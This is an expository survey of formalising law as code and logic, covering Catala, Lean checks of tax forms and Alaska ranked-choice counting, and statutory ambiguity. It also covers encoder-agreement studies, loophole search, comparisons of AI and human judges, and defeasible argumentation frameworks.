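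e1 = ⟨ | the couple files a joint return and qualifies :- $500,000⟩
e2 = ⟨ | the seller is an unmarried surviving spouse, sells within
     two years of the death, and the couple qualified
     just before it :- $500,000⟩
```

Four sellers produce the four possible outcomes.

| Seller | j | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, lived there for three years | true | none | $250,000 |
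| Married couple who qualify and file jointly | true | e1 | $500,000 |
| Widow who sells three months after the death and files jointly for that year | true | e1 and e2 | conflict |
| Single, lived there for one year | false | none | empty |

The widow's case is possible because US law generally allows a surviving spouse to file a joint return for the year of the death. Both exceptions give $500,000, but Catala still stops with an error, as λ_law would for the goods stolen from interstate trains. This conflict is a programming mistake, not an ambiguity in the law, and the programmer can fix it by marking one exception as an exception to the other.

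A lawyer would know that the fourth seller can exclude nothing, but the expression gives no result because it contains no rule for people who fail the basic test. Catala treats yes-or-no conditions as false until a rule makes them true, but it has no default for amounts of money, so somebody has to write in the zero.

The simplified version also contains a less obvious mistake. When exactly one exception applies, Catala returns its value without evaluating j. Suppose a couple lived in the home from January 2019 to January 2021 and then moved out. One of them died in December 2023, and the other sold the home in November 2025. The couple still qualified just before the death, so e2 applies and the limit is $500,000. But by the time of the sale, the survivor had lived there for only about two months of the previous five years and so failed the basic test. The published Catala code avoids this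 mistake by checking whether the seller can exclude anything before applying the limit.

The programmer also has to decide how long "two years" is, because Catala has no built-in "year". Merigoux and colleagues enter 730 days, because a regulation under section 121 counts a year as 365 days.

Catala's designers also proved part of its compiler correct. They used a proof assistant called F\* to show that the most delicate step in translating Catala into ordinary program code preserves the program's meaning. The proof is about 3,500 lines long and took one person a month. While writing it, they found that the first theorem they had hoped to prove was false. The proof leaves out some features of the language, and the working compiler uses separately written code for this step, which they compared with the proved version by eye. Even a fully proved compiler would not close the specification gap.

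### Errors that formalisation exposed

Merigoux and colleagues also formalised the calculation of French family benefits. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and the code is about 1,500 lines long, including the legal text. They found no differences between its results and those of the government's online benefits simulator. They then read the simulator's source code, part of a project called OpenFisca, and found a missing exception: the income cap does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca corrected the error after they reported it.

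Close reading prompted by the formalisation uncovered the mistake, without any proof. Heydari and Leowald place it in the software the benefits agency uses in production, but the 2021 paper traces it only to the code behind the simulator. The paper therefore doesn't show that any family received the wrong payment.

The theorem prover Lean helped find a different error in 2022. *Debugging Tax Forms with Lean*, a blog post by gauntlet173, describes how Chris Bailey, an American law student, encoded a US tax regulation and Form 8824, the official form meant to implement it. Bailey then tested whether the two always give property received in an exchange the same tax basis, the figure used to calculate a later gain. Lean verified a counterexample that Bailey had taken from an example in the regulation. If both encodings are faithful, the form is wrong in that case. A lawyer would still have to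 check the encodings, but would know which case to look at.

It is unclear whether any French agency was using Catala to calculate real taxes or benefits in 2026. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, an earlier paper by two of Catala's designers and a colleague, reported that the tax authority was officially moving to another tool, Mlang. Mlang compiles the authority's existing income-tax program into modern languages, whereas Catala would require rewriting the rules from the legal text.

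### Alaska's ranked-choice elections

In *Counting by the Book*, Horowitz (2026) used Lean to check election results against the law. In Alaska's general elections, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating this until two candidates remain. Horowitz modelled the counting statute (AS 15.15.350) and a regulation covering voters who rank the same candidate more than once (6 AAC 25.072).

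The formalisation defines terms such as "overvote", specifies which outcomes the law permits, and includes a program that counts the votes. The main theorem is that, in every possible election, the law as Horowitz reads it permits a candidate to win after a given series of eliminations exactly when the program lists that result. The law can permit more than one result because officials break ties by lot.

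Horowitz then applied the program to 115 contests from 2022 and 2024 and had Lean's kernel check the results. Grouping identical ballots made this manageable, because the 192,289 ballots in one special election contained only 691 different patterns. Each contest had one permitted winner, assuming the published ballot records are accurate and the program reads them correctly.

The state's counting software is proprietary, so Horowitz could not inspect it. Horowitz instead wrote a second model and adjusted its rules until it reproduced all 22 published reports of contests that went beyond the first round. The two models agree on every winner, but they count 75 ballot records differently.

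Most of these differences come from the word "disregard" in the regulation. Officials must count a repeated candidate at the highest ranking and "disregard" the others. One voter ranked Nick Begich first, second and third, and Sarah Palin fourth. Under the statute, two skipped rankings in a row make a ballot inactive. If disregarding the extra marks leaves the second and third rankings blank, the ballot becomes inactive once Begich is eliminated. If the marks remain but don't count as votes, the ballot goes to Palin. Horowitz's reading of the law gives the vote to Palin, while the model that matches the official results drops it. Differences of this kind affect 72 ballots.

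The other three involve overvotes, where a voter gives two candidates the same ranking. Under the statute, an overvote makes a ballot inactive when officials reach it "at the highest ranking for a continuing candidate". Horowitz therefore skips an overvote if both candidates are already out of the race, while the model matching the official results never counts any rankings below an overvote.

Horowitz had to fill smaller gaps too. The statute never expressly directs officials to eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, and only specifies what happens to the votes if that candidate is defeated. It also covers a tie for last place between two candidates but not among three. Horowitz defends the choices on overvotes and duplicates by citing the statute's wording and Alaskan court decisions that favour counting votes where the law reasonably allows it. Lean cannot assess ordinary legal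 arguments like these.

Horowitz used language models, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the proofs, but wrote or personally reviewed all the major definitions and theorem statements. This division of labour is sensible because the kernel checks only the proofs. The choices in the definitions could matter in a close race. The two models' final margins differ by up to seven votes, and the winner of one state House race in 2022 led by seven, although none of the disputed ballots came from that race.

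### Why larger bodies of law are harder

Governments already run a great deal of law as ordinary software. According to Merigoux and colleagues, the French income-tax system contained 80,000 lines of code in a language the tax authority had developed for itself and 6,000 lines in C. The formalisations described above are much smaller and are hard to extend for several reasons.

Statutes refer to one another, sometimes to versions that no longer apply. The British Nationality Act made some people citizens in 1983 if they already had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 "as then in force". Sadri's program relies on the user to enter whether they had that right. To work it out, the program would need the 1971 Act with its amendments up to that date. Definitions are also scattered, as with the meaning of "year" in section 121. French family benefits depend on a coefficient that the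 government updates every year, so even a correct program soon gives wrong amounts unless someone maintains it.

When the law changes, the old rule often still applies to earlier events. For example, most Americans could deduct at most $10,000 in state and local taxes for 2024. For 2025, the basic limit is $40,000, which falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000 but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 therefore has a limit of $25,000 for 2025, but the old limit still applies if they file their 2024 return late. A program must keep both rules and record which year each one covers.

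Han, Takashima and colleagues, whose own system uses language models to write tax software, give figures in *Law and Order* (2026) that suggest how quickly such software can grow. OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing tax returns, grew from 14,114 lines for 2024 to 16,060 for 2025. Three new form programs account for 1,478 of the extra lines. These figures understate the work of updating, because changing a rate or threshold adds no lines.

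How hard the code is to maintain also depends on how closely it follows the statute. Bailey's approach lets a programmer merge several provisions into one efficient algorithm and prove that it agrees with the law. But he found it hard to separate the statute from the regulations made under it. gauntlet173 also points out that when one provision changes, a programmer may not know which part of the merged algorithm to fix. The theorems help, because a programmer can rewrite them to match the new law and use them to test the revised code.

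The French tax authority's older code has no such safeguard. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, quotes an expression from it that nobody could match to an article of law without knowing what the programmer meant. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko say the system gets harder to maintain as tax law changes. Catala code is laid out paragraph by paragraph alongside the law, which should make it easier to find what needs changing, but an amendment to a basic concept can still affect rules throughout the program, as the dates for parenthood did in the Nationality Act.

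### Lawyers, programmers and money

Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at a French government agency about how they turn law into software. The lawyers are supposed to write a detailed specification that the programmers then implement, often without looking at the statute again, but it leaves so much unclear that the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. Failures can be serious. France abandoned a new military payroll system after three attempts to modernise the old one, and some families received a payment of three cents.

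Merigoux and colleagues want a lawyer and a programmer to write the code together. Working this way, they covered about 15% of section 121 of the US tax code in four two-hour sessions. At that speed, the whole section would take more than 50 hours, though they expect the remaining provisions to be simpler. They estimate that a small team could formalise the entire tax code in a few years. This is a bold estimate to base on part of one section, and it leaves out the work of keeping the formalised version up to date.

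Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can check code written by others. After a short introduction, 18 French law students compared the Catala code for part of section 121 with the legal text. The researchers had deliberately changed one "at most" in the code to "at least". Seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging, given that the students had no programming experience and were reading foreign tax law. The result is less encouraging for Heydari and Leowald's plan to print code beside the statute for lawyers to review, because five students vouched for a rule that was wrong.

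Few projects have published their costs in money. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, which found that Direct File, the US tax authority's free online filing service, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. They use the figure to show how expensive manual formalisation is, but it covers a complete public service, which also needs screens, security, identity checks and a connection to the authority's systems. The total doesn't show how much was spent on the tax rules.

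The figure also leaves out some costs. The developers could start from official forms and instructions, in which government staff had already turned much of the statute into numbered steps. Direct File handled only fairly common tax situations, and the figure excludes the yearly work of updating the rules. The $16 million is therefore a poor guide to the cost of formalising the whole tax code.

### Which provisions have worked

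The successful projects mainly cover rules that use dates, amounts, family relationships or marks on a ballot to determine a sum, a status or a winner. Officials usually have these facts on record, and in most cases the law sets out what follows from them. That is why the Nationality Act program handles citizenship by birth far better than requirements such as good character, which it leaves undecided.

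Independent answers to compare with also help, because without them a programmer who misunderstands a rule may write the same misunderstanding into both the code and its tests. Horowitz had 22 official reports, Merigoux and colleagues had a French government simulator, and Bailey had worked examples in the regulation. Such answers can be wrong too, as the simulator was, but a lawyer can at least look where they disagree with the code.

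Even in these favourable areas, unusual cases required legal judgement. Alaska's rules give a clear result for a properly completed ballot, and Horowitz had to interpret them mainly for ballots filled in incorrectly. Unusual cases are much more common under broad standards such as good faith or reasonable care, which none of these projects tried to reduce to rules.

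## Why can one legal text be formalised in several ways?

Horowitz's two models of Alaska's election law give different results for 72 ballots because "disregard" has two defensible readings. Anyone who translates law into logic faces choices like this. Some come from the grammar of a sentence, some from general words such as "vehicle", and some from a conflict between a law's wording and its purpose.

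### "And", "or", "if" and "unless"

The American law professor Layman Allen wrote about the grammatical problem in *Symbolic Logic: A Razor-Edged Tool for Drafting and Interpreting Legal Documents* (1957). Words such as "and", "or", "if" and "unless" join the parts of a legal sentence without showing which parts belong together. Logicians use brackets to show this. Allen thought drafters often choose vague words on purpose but usually create syntactic ambiguity by accident. He wanted them to lay out rules so that the structure was visible.

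A US sentencing statute shows how much can depend on a missing bracket. It lets judges go below the minimum sentence for some drug offenders, on several conditions. One is that the defendant "does not have" three things, which the statute lists and joins with "and":

- A: more than four criminal history points, leaving out points from the most minor offences;
- B: a prior three-point offence;
- C: a prior two-point violent offence.

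The condition has two logical forms.

```
Reading 1:  (not A) and (not B) and (not C)
Reading 2:  not (A and B and C)
```

Ordinary English allows both readings. A sign telling people not to drink and drive forbids only the combination, but a doctor who tells a patient not to eat, drink and smoke before an operation forbids each of the three. Mark Pulsifer, whose case the Supreme Court decided in 2024, had A and B but not C, so he failed the condition on Reading 1 and met it on Reading 2. The two readings agree only when a defendant has none of the three or all of them, which covers two of the eight possible combinations. The Court chose Reading 1 by six votes to three.

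Logic can help with such a choice. Someone with both B and C would seem to have at least five points, and therefore A as well. A solver can prove from this premise that A is redundant on Reading 2. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant, and the majority relied on this argument. Pulsifer replied that some convictions, such as very old ones, could be three-point offences without adding any points to the total. The majority rejected that, but the two sides disagreed about a premise, and the solver could have used either version.

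The word "unless" creates a different ambiguity. If a lease allows no dogs unless the landlord agrees, a tenant clearly may not keep a dog when the landlord refuses. It's less clear whether the landlord's agreement is enough by itself. If it is, a tenant whose landlord agrees may keep a dog even if the building's rules forbid dogs. If the agreement only lifts the ban in the lease, the building's rules still prevent the tenant from keeping one.

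### Vehicles in the park

The best-known discussion of open texture is a 1958 exchange between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the uncertain ones its penumbra. He argued that nobody can deduce the answer from the rule in the penumbra, so a judge has to choose, and that the choice can be good or bad given the rule's purpose.

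The rule could be written in logic as "if *x* is a vehicle and someone takes *x* into the park, that person breaks the rule". A programmer could let the user decide whether something is a vehicle, as the Nationality Act program did with "good character", or could define the term. If a vehicle is anything with a motor, the program forbids an electric wheelchair and allows a bicycle. If a vehicle is anything on wheels that carries a person, it forbids both. Both definitions cover the car, so tests that use only core cases would not distinguish them.

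Fuller denied that even the core meaning of a word settles whether a rule applies. Suppose some citizens want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller thought a car seems like an easy case only because we already have an idea of what the rule is for. His second example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sits upright and dozes off. Another settles down on a bench with a pillow and blanket but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Read literally, the rule applies only to the first man, but Fuller thought a judge could sensibly fine the second and let the first go.

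If Hart is right, a programmer can encode the core and mark the penumbra as a question for a person. Fuller's view is harder to accommodate. The programmer could make the rule apply only when a vehicle would defeat the rule's purpose, but people may disagree about what that purpose is. A rule meant to keep the park quiet might admit an electric car, while one meant to protect children would not. Still, cases like the truck on a pedestal are rare. A program that gives the right answer about ordinary cars is useful if its users can recognise unusual cases and take them to someone else.

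Some judges have consulted language models about the meaning of general words. UChicago News mentions a US appellate judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Against AI Jurisprudence*, by Pruss and Allen, says supporters of this practice hope that models can supply empirical evidence of what words mean to ordinary people and so leave less to the judge's own preferences. Pruss and Allen call this a false promise. Experiments in *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion, and that the models' judgements correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Newer models may be steadier, but even perfect evidence of how people use the word "vehicle" wouldn't settle the case of Fuller's truck, because everybody already agrees that the truck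 is a vehicle.

### When the literal result is absurd

In 1882 Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. New York's statutes on wills had no exception for murderers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the state's highest court accepted that the statutes, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but refused to let him have it. The majority argued that the legislature could not have intended this result and that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Two judges dissented, arguing that the legislature had specified how a will could be changed or revoked and that the courts had no power to add to the list.

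There are at least three ways to formalise the law after that case.

```
P1:  x inherits if a valid will names x
P2:  x inherits if a valid will names x
     and x did not murder the person who made it
P3:  x inherits if a valid will names x
     and x would not profit from x's own wrong
```

P1 follows the dissent. P2 and P3 both prevent Palmer from inheriting, but they can give different results for a nephew who kills his aunt by driving recklessly. He inherits under P2 because he didn't murder her, but he probably doesn't inherit under P3.

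The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who made the case famous, pointed out that the law does not always apply the principle behind P3. For example, someone who trespasses on land for long enough can acquire a right to cross it. A programmer who treated "nobody may profit from a wrong" as a rule without exceptions would misstate other parts of the law.

Courts disagree about how readily to depart from a provision's wording. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Australian High Court's leading statement that the legal meaning of a provision will ordinarily be its grammatical meaning, but "not always", because its context, its purpose or the consequences of a literal reading may require another. On that approach, a programmer may translate every word accurately and still encode the wrong legal meaning.

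### Experiments with independent encoders

Witt and colleagues also tested how far people agree when they encode the same provisions separately. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968, working up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks. They used Turnip, a language that lets some rules override others and has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research or study. They then met for two hours to agree on the main "atoms", the basic true-or-false statements from which they would build the rules, and encoded three other sections in the second week.

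A later experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), used almost the same provisions. Eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned a method for turning sentences into atoms and rules. They first encoded three sections while the researchers monitored them, then five more without monitoring. The study has not been peer-reviewed.

Witt and colleagues measured similarity by counting the atoms or rules that two encodings shared and dividing by the average total. The later paper reports a percentage similarity between its two groups but gives no formula, so the two experiments' figures may not be strictly comparable. Both teams compared the encodings as written and again after tidying. Witt and colleagues standardised names and tenses and corrected faulty rules, while the later researchers matched items by hand when they judged the meaning to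 be the same.

| Experiment | Atoms as written | Atoms after tidying | Rules as written | Rules after tidying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues, working alone | 4.3% | 39.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Witt and colleagues, after agreeing atoms | 57.6% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| Dhaka groups, without monitoring | 46.8% | 58.2% | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Dhaka groups, with monitoring | 88.9% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 97.3% |

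The measure compares the text of the rules, not their effects, so the zero result doesn't show that the three lawyers read the Act in incompatible ways. For example, "if A or B, then C" has the same effect as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but counts as different. Much of the variation also came from the level of detail. One assistant used a single atom for "research or study", while another split the same part of the Act into eight atoms.

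Some of the differences affect results. Section 40(2) lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two assistants encoded these as obligations, so the program can detect a decision-maker who ignored one. The third wrote a rule from which the program infers that the decision-maker *has* considered them, so it can't detect the omission. Using a single atom for "research or study" is also risky, because an Australian court has considered the two words separately.

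Another pair of encodings can give different results when a fact is missing. The Act gives authors of literary works, other than computer programs, certain rights over commercial rental. One assistant made "not a computer program" a condition of the right, and another made computer programs an exception to it. Witt and colleagues treat both as technically sound, but by their account of the logic, a rule applies only once somebody has established all its conditions. If nobody has entered whether the work is a computer program, the version with the exception grants the right and the other gives no result.

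The near-perfect agreement in Dhaka calls for as much caution as the zero. The researchers who designed the method also monitored the students, and members of each group could settle their differences before anyone measured them. Groups can also agree on a mistake. Section 31 defines copyright for the Act "unless the contrary intention appears", a phrase drafters use so that a definition does not apply where another provision uses the word differently. The worked example in the 2025 paper turns the phrase into a rule that copyright does not subsist in the work at all if the contrary intention appears. Two groups that copied this rule would agree completely, but both would be wrong on the usual reading of the phrase.

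The paper attributes some of the disagreement to participants misunderstanding or overlooking parts of the Act. So the figures mix differences of notation, errors and defensible differences of interpretation, and neither experiment separates them. Researchers could separate them by running every encoding on the same few hundred hypothetical cases and having copyright lawyers examine the cases where the results differ.

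### Machines that look for loopholes

A literal formalisation can be useful because it ignores what everyone assumes the law means. Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher at Yale, makes this case in *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), an essay for Lawfare. He co-taught a class on security, law and logic with the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac, who explained theorem provers and model checkers to the students. A model checker explores the states a system can reach and reports any route to a forbidden one. Microsoft used one to find faults in device drivers, which had been crashing Windows. Shapiro argues that machines that apply rules more literally than their authors did can find loopholes before lawyers do.

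Suppose the park rule forbids anyone to bring a vehicle into the park. A user could encode the rule and search for a series of acts that ends with someone driving a car in the park, though nobody has broken the rule. The program might return one in which someone carries the parts in through the gate and assembles the car inside. Someone who thinks of the rule as "no cars in the park" may never consider this.

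Shapiro has a commercial interest in the method. According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, his company translates rules on employee benefit plans into formal logic and applies theorem-proving tools to them. He also warns that people could use AI to exploit gaps in the law much as hackers exploit software bugs, according to TalksOnLaw's *Law as Code*.

The search shows that the encoded wording permits the car. Whether the law permits it depends on what a court would do, and courts treat loopholes very differently in different fields of law. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory had set up a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within days, so that the transfer would meet the tax code's definition of a reorganisation and be taxed less. The US Supreme Court held that Congress had not had this kind of transaction in mind, and she had to pay the tax. In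 1899, by contrast, Germany's highest court held that tapping someone's electricity was not theft, because the theft provision covered only the taking of a "thing" and electricity wasn't one. The legislature had to create a new offence the following year. A solver could have found either loophole, but the courts accepted only the one in the theft provision.

An argument from the text to the law therefore needs another premise, that the court will keep to the wording in this case. The premise is strong in criminal law, where many legal systems forbid judges to extend an offence by analogy, and weak in tax avoidance. A lawyer who reports a loophole should state this premise.

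In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) describes a German project that used language models to look for legal loopholes on a larger scale. The researchers say they found many that nobody had recorded before, and published only those they thought would do no serious harm. They accept that courts deal with most exploits through interpretation, but fear that cheap legal reasoning could produce more than courts can handle. Until courts rule on these loopholes, nobody can be sure how many are gaps in the law itself and not only in its wording. Legislators can use such a list before courts rule, since rewording a doubtful provision costs less than litigating it.

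### Is there a correct formalisation?

The answer depends partly on one's theory of law. On Hart's view, a formalisation of a rule's core, where its meaning is clear, can be correct or incorrect. In the penumbra of borderline cases, the law is not yet settled, so a program's definite answer takes the place of a decision that belongs to a judge.

Dworkin rejected this, holding that even hard cases generally have a right answer, which follows from the interpretation that best fits and justifies the legal system as a whole. He imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, who could find it. Hercules may have to consider constitutional principles, earlier decisions and political morality to decide whether Palmer inherits, rather than translate the statute sentence by sentence. Even if every case has a right answer, there may be no manageable set of rules from which a machine could derive it.

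The American legal realists studied how courts decide cases. Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose work inspired them, described the law in 1897 as predictions of what courts will do. Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that the maxims judges cite when they interpret statutes come in opposing pairs. For example, a court should not go beyond the text, but it may do so to carry out the text's purpose. A judge can therefore cite an accepted maxim for either result. A realist would judge a formalisation by how well it predicts decisions. Predicting them might require inputs that a lawyer would not list as premises in a brief, such as how much sympathy the defendant arouses.

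Witt and colleagues describe encoded rules as one subjective interpretation, because Australia's constitution reserves the final reading of statutes to the courts. The courts decide only actual disputes, so a team cannot ask them in advance to confirm that its code is right. Legal errors in the code of Australia's "robodebt" system led to hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts and a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

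### Human and AI judges compared

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tests the realists' claim about sympathy by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision was either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, and precedent did not affect them as it affected GPT-4o. The model followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but did not succeed.

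They later compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges in an experiment that Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* summarises. In the test case, a passenger is hurt in a car accident while a friend is driving, and the court must decide which place's law applies. The researchers varied the location, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or an open-ended standard. GPT-5 always gave the answer they had classed as legally correct. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to UChicago News's report on Posner's April 2026 lecture about the research.

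Posner calls the models formalists and doesn't conclude that they are better judges. He asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. A perfect score also makes sense only if there is a right answer. Assuming one is reasonable for a fixed rule, but under an open-ended standard a realist, or Hart, might say that some of the judges' "errors" were permissible choices.

The first experiment had only about eight judges for each version of the case, and both experiments used models that newer ones have replaced. They also tested decisions, not translation into logic. If the pattern holds for translation, a model could be good at writing down the official rule but bad at anticipating where a court would depart from it, as the New York court did in the case of Palmer's grandfather's estate.

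Different models may also reflect different views of the law. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract for a better offer when damages would fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers and economists have argued about this question for decades, and a firm may unknowingly take a side when it chooses a model.

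The design around the model can do the same. A paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Shanklin, Novelli, Sartor & Floridi on Legal AI Architectures* (2026) argues that choices about how to represent legal knowledge and organise inference correspond to positions in disputes among legal philosophers. Heydari and Leowald's design, for example, computes results where the law is determinate and checks only structure where the law calls for judgement, which is close to Hart's division between core and penumbra. A follower of Fuller would object that nobody can draw that line before seeing the case. Shanklin and his co-authors conclude that a design's assumptions should suit the legal setting where people use it, and that using one design everywhere may not suit the variety of legal practice.

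These disagreements are old. Coan and Surden (2025) trace the hope of removing human subjectivity from judging back to at least Jeremy Bentham, and find an echo of it in the apparent neutrality of language models. In a paper introduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Yung on the End of Law* (2026), Corey Rayburn Yung argues more broadly that the dispute over generative AI continues earlier ones about how far law can do without fallible human judgement.

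### Recording rival readings

A supporter of formalisation can accept all this and reply that the program can contain several readings, with a switch for each choice. In Pulsifer's case, a switch *s* would select Reading 1 when it is true and Reading 2 when it is false. For a defendant with none of the three items on the list, the solver can prove that the condition holds whatever the value of *s*. For Pulsifer, it returns *s* = true as the value for which he fails the condition. The lawyers then know which question of interpretation they have to argue, which is better than a prose brief that adopts one reading without mentioning the other.

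Ten independent choices between two readings produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the law, and an eleventh doubles the number. A lawyer who spent five minutes checking each version would need about 85 hours. A solver can often avoid checking them one by one, because it can treat the choices as unknowns and search for a combination of readings under which the conclusion fails. If there is none, the conclusion holds in all 1,024 versions.

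When the conclusion holds in some versions and fails in others, the client will want to know which version a court would adopt. If a lawyer is 90% confident of each of the ten choices and the choices are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In practice the choices are often linked, for instance because courts presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute. Adding that presumption as a premise removes many versions, but the other side can dispute it.

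People also have to write the alternatives down. A lawyer and a programmer can catch each other's misunderstandings by writing the code together and agreeing on each translation, as Jotwell describes. But unless they also record the readings they rejected, people who use the code later can't see that a choice was made. A proof that covers "every reading" covers only the readings on the list. A programmer who encoded New York's law of wills in 1880 could have included every grammatical reading of the statute and still left out the one on which Elmer Palmer lost.

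## How can logic represent arguments that can be defeated?

A lawyer who knew only that Elmer Palmer was named as a beneficiary in his grandfather's valid will would conclude that he inherits. If the lawyer then learned that Elmer had murdered his grandfather, the lawyer would have to withdraw that conclusion under *Riggs v. Palmer*. Such a conclusion is defeasible, meaning that new facts, exceptions or counterarguments can defeat it.

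Lean and Z3 use monotonic logic, in which adding premises never removes a conclusion. A conclusion holds in every case where the premises are all true, and further premises can only narrow those cases. A lawyer who enters "anyone named in a valid will inherits" and "a murderer does not inherit from the victim" can therefore prove both that Palmer inherits and that he does not. Because these conclusions contradict each other, any other statement can be proved too.

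The usual fix is to write the exception into the rule. But then somebody has to rewrite the rule whenever a court or legislature adds an exception, and an heir has to establish that no exception applies, including that the heir is not a murderer. In *Argumentation in AI and law*, Sartor describes a long dispute between researchers who accept these drawbacks and others, himself included, who want to keep rules and exceptions separate, as statutes do. He grants that purely deductive systems have worked well in fields such as tax and social security. Catala also keeps exceptions separate from rules, but it can't represent two parties arguing for opposite results.

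Modgil and Prakken's *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) treats defeasible reasoning as a way of drawing reasonable conclusions that the premises do not guarantee, rather than as a way of coping with contradictory information. The lawyer who knew only about the will reasoned this way from consistent premises.

### A claim, a defence and a reply

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simple model of such disputes, called an abstract argumentation framework. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, and it leaves out the arguments' content.

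Suppose a company orders a machine for €20,000, finds a defect and refuses to pay. The parties make three arguments.

- A: The buyer agreed to the price, so it owes €20,000.
- B: The machine is defective and the buyer has cancelled the contract, so it owes nothing.
- C: The buyer reported the defect too late, so it had no right to cancel.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B, so C defends A against B. Whether to accept an argument depends on whether it is defended. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each of that argument's attackers, something in the set attacks the attacker. Let Γ(S) be all the arguments that the set S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that Γ leaves unchanged. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the standard way to compute it, which is to start with the empty set and apply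 Γ until nothing changes.

```
E0 = { }
E1 = Γ(E0) = {C}        nothing attacks C
E2 = Γ(E1) = {A, C}     C attacks B, the only attacker of A
E3 = Γ(E2) = {A, C}     no change
```

We accept A and C, so the buyer owes the price. If the seller had never made argument C, the grounded extension would be {B} and the buyer would owe nothing. The buyer might reply with argument D, that the seller cannot complain about a late report because the seller knew about the defect and hid it. D attacks C, and the grounded extension becomes {B, D}. Each new argument reverses the result, which could not happen in classical logic.

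The grounded extension is cautious, so if two arguments attack each other and nothing else is relevant, it contains neither. Dung also defined complete, preferred and stable extensions, which *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) lists alongside the grounded one. In the example above, there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments. Sartor calls an argument "justified" if it is accepted on every correct assignment and "merely defensible" if it is accepted only on some. Many arguments in real briefs would be merely defensible, and a lawyer would want to know which ones.

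### Rules, attacks and priorities

Dung's model doesn't specify where attacks come from. ASPIC+, a framework that Henry Prakken developed with several colleagues, builds arguments from premises and two kinds of rule. A strict rule, written A → B, means that B certainly holds if A does. A defeasible rule, written A ⇒ B, means that B presumably holds if A does. The rules of calendar arithmetic are strict, while most legal rules are defeasible. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) lists the three kinds of attack. The examples below are all attacks on the argument "the machine is defective, so the buyer may cancel".

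| Attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | an ordinary premise | The machine works. |
| Rebutting | the conclusion of a defeasible rule | The buyer waived its rights, so it may not cancel. |
| Undercutting | the use of a defeasible rule in this case | The rule on cancelling does not cover second-hand machines. |

*On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) points out that an argument ending in a defeasible rule cannot rebut one ending in a strict rule. Marking a legal rule as strict therefore rules out some counterarguments to its conclusion.

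When two arguments rebut each other, priorities between their rules can settle the conflict. Lawyers have general principles for setting these priorities, such as the principle that a later statute prevails over an earlier one. In the 1990s, Prakken and Sartor showed how to treat the priorities themselves as conclusions that the parties can argue about.

Sartor's example is a driver, Lisa, who faces a €100 fine for driving at 80 km/h where the limit is 50. She replies that she had to speed to prevent a greater harm. These two arguments rebut each other, so both are merely defensible. A third argument gives priority to the rule on necessity because it is an exception to the speeding rule, and Lisa wins. The other side then undercuts her argument: she was only trying to reach a business meeting on time, and the necessity rule doesn't cover that. The fine stands. (Sartor's steps correctly show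 Lisa winning once the exception has priority, but his next sentence names the argument for the fine as the justified one.)

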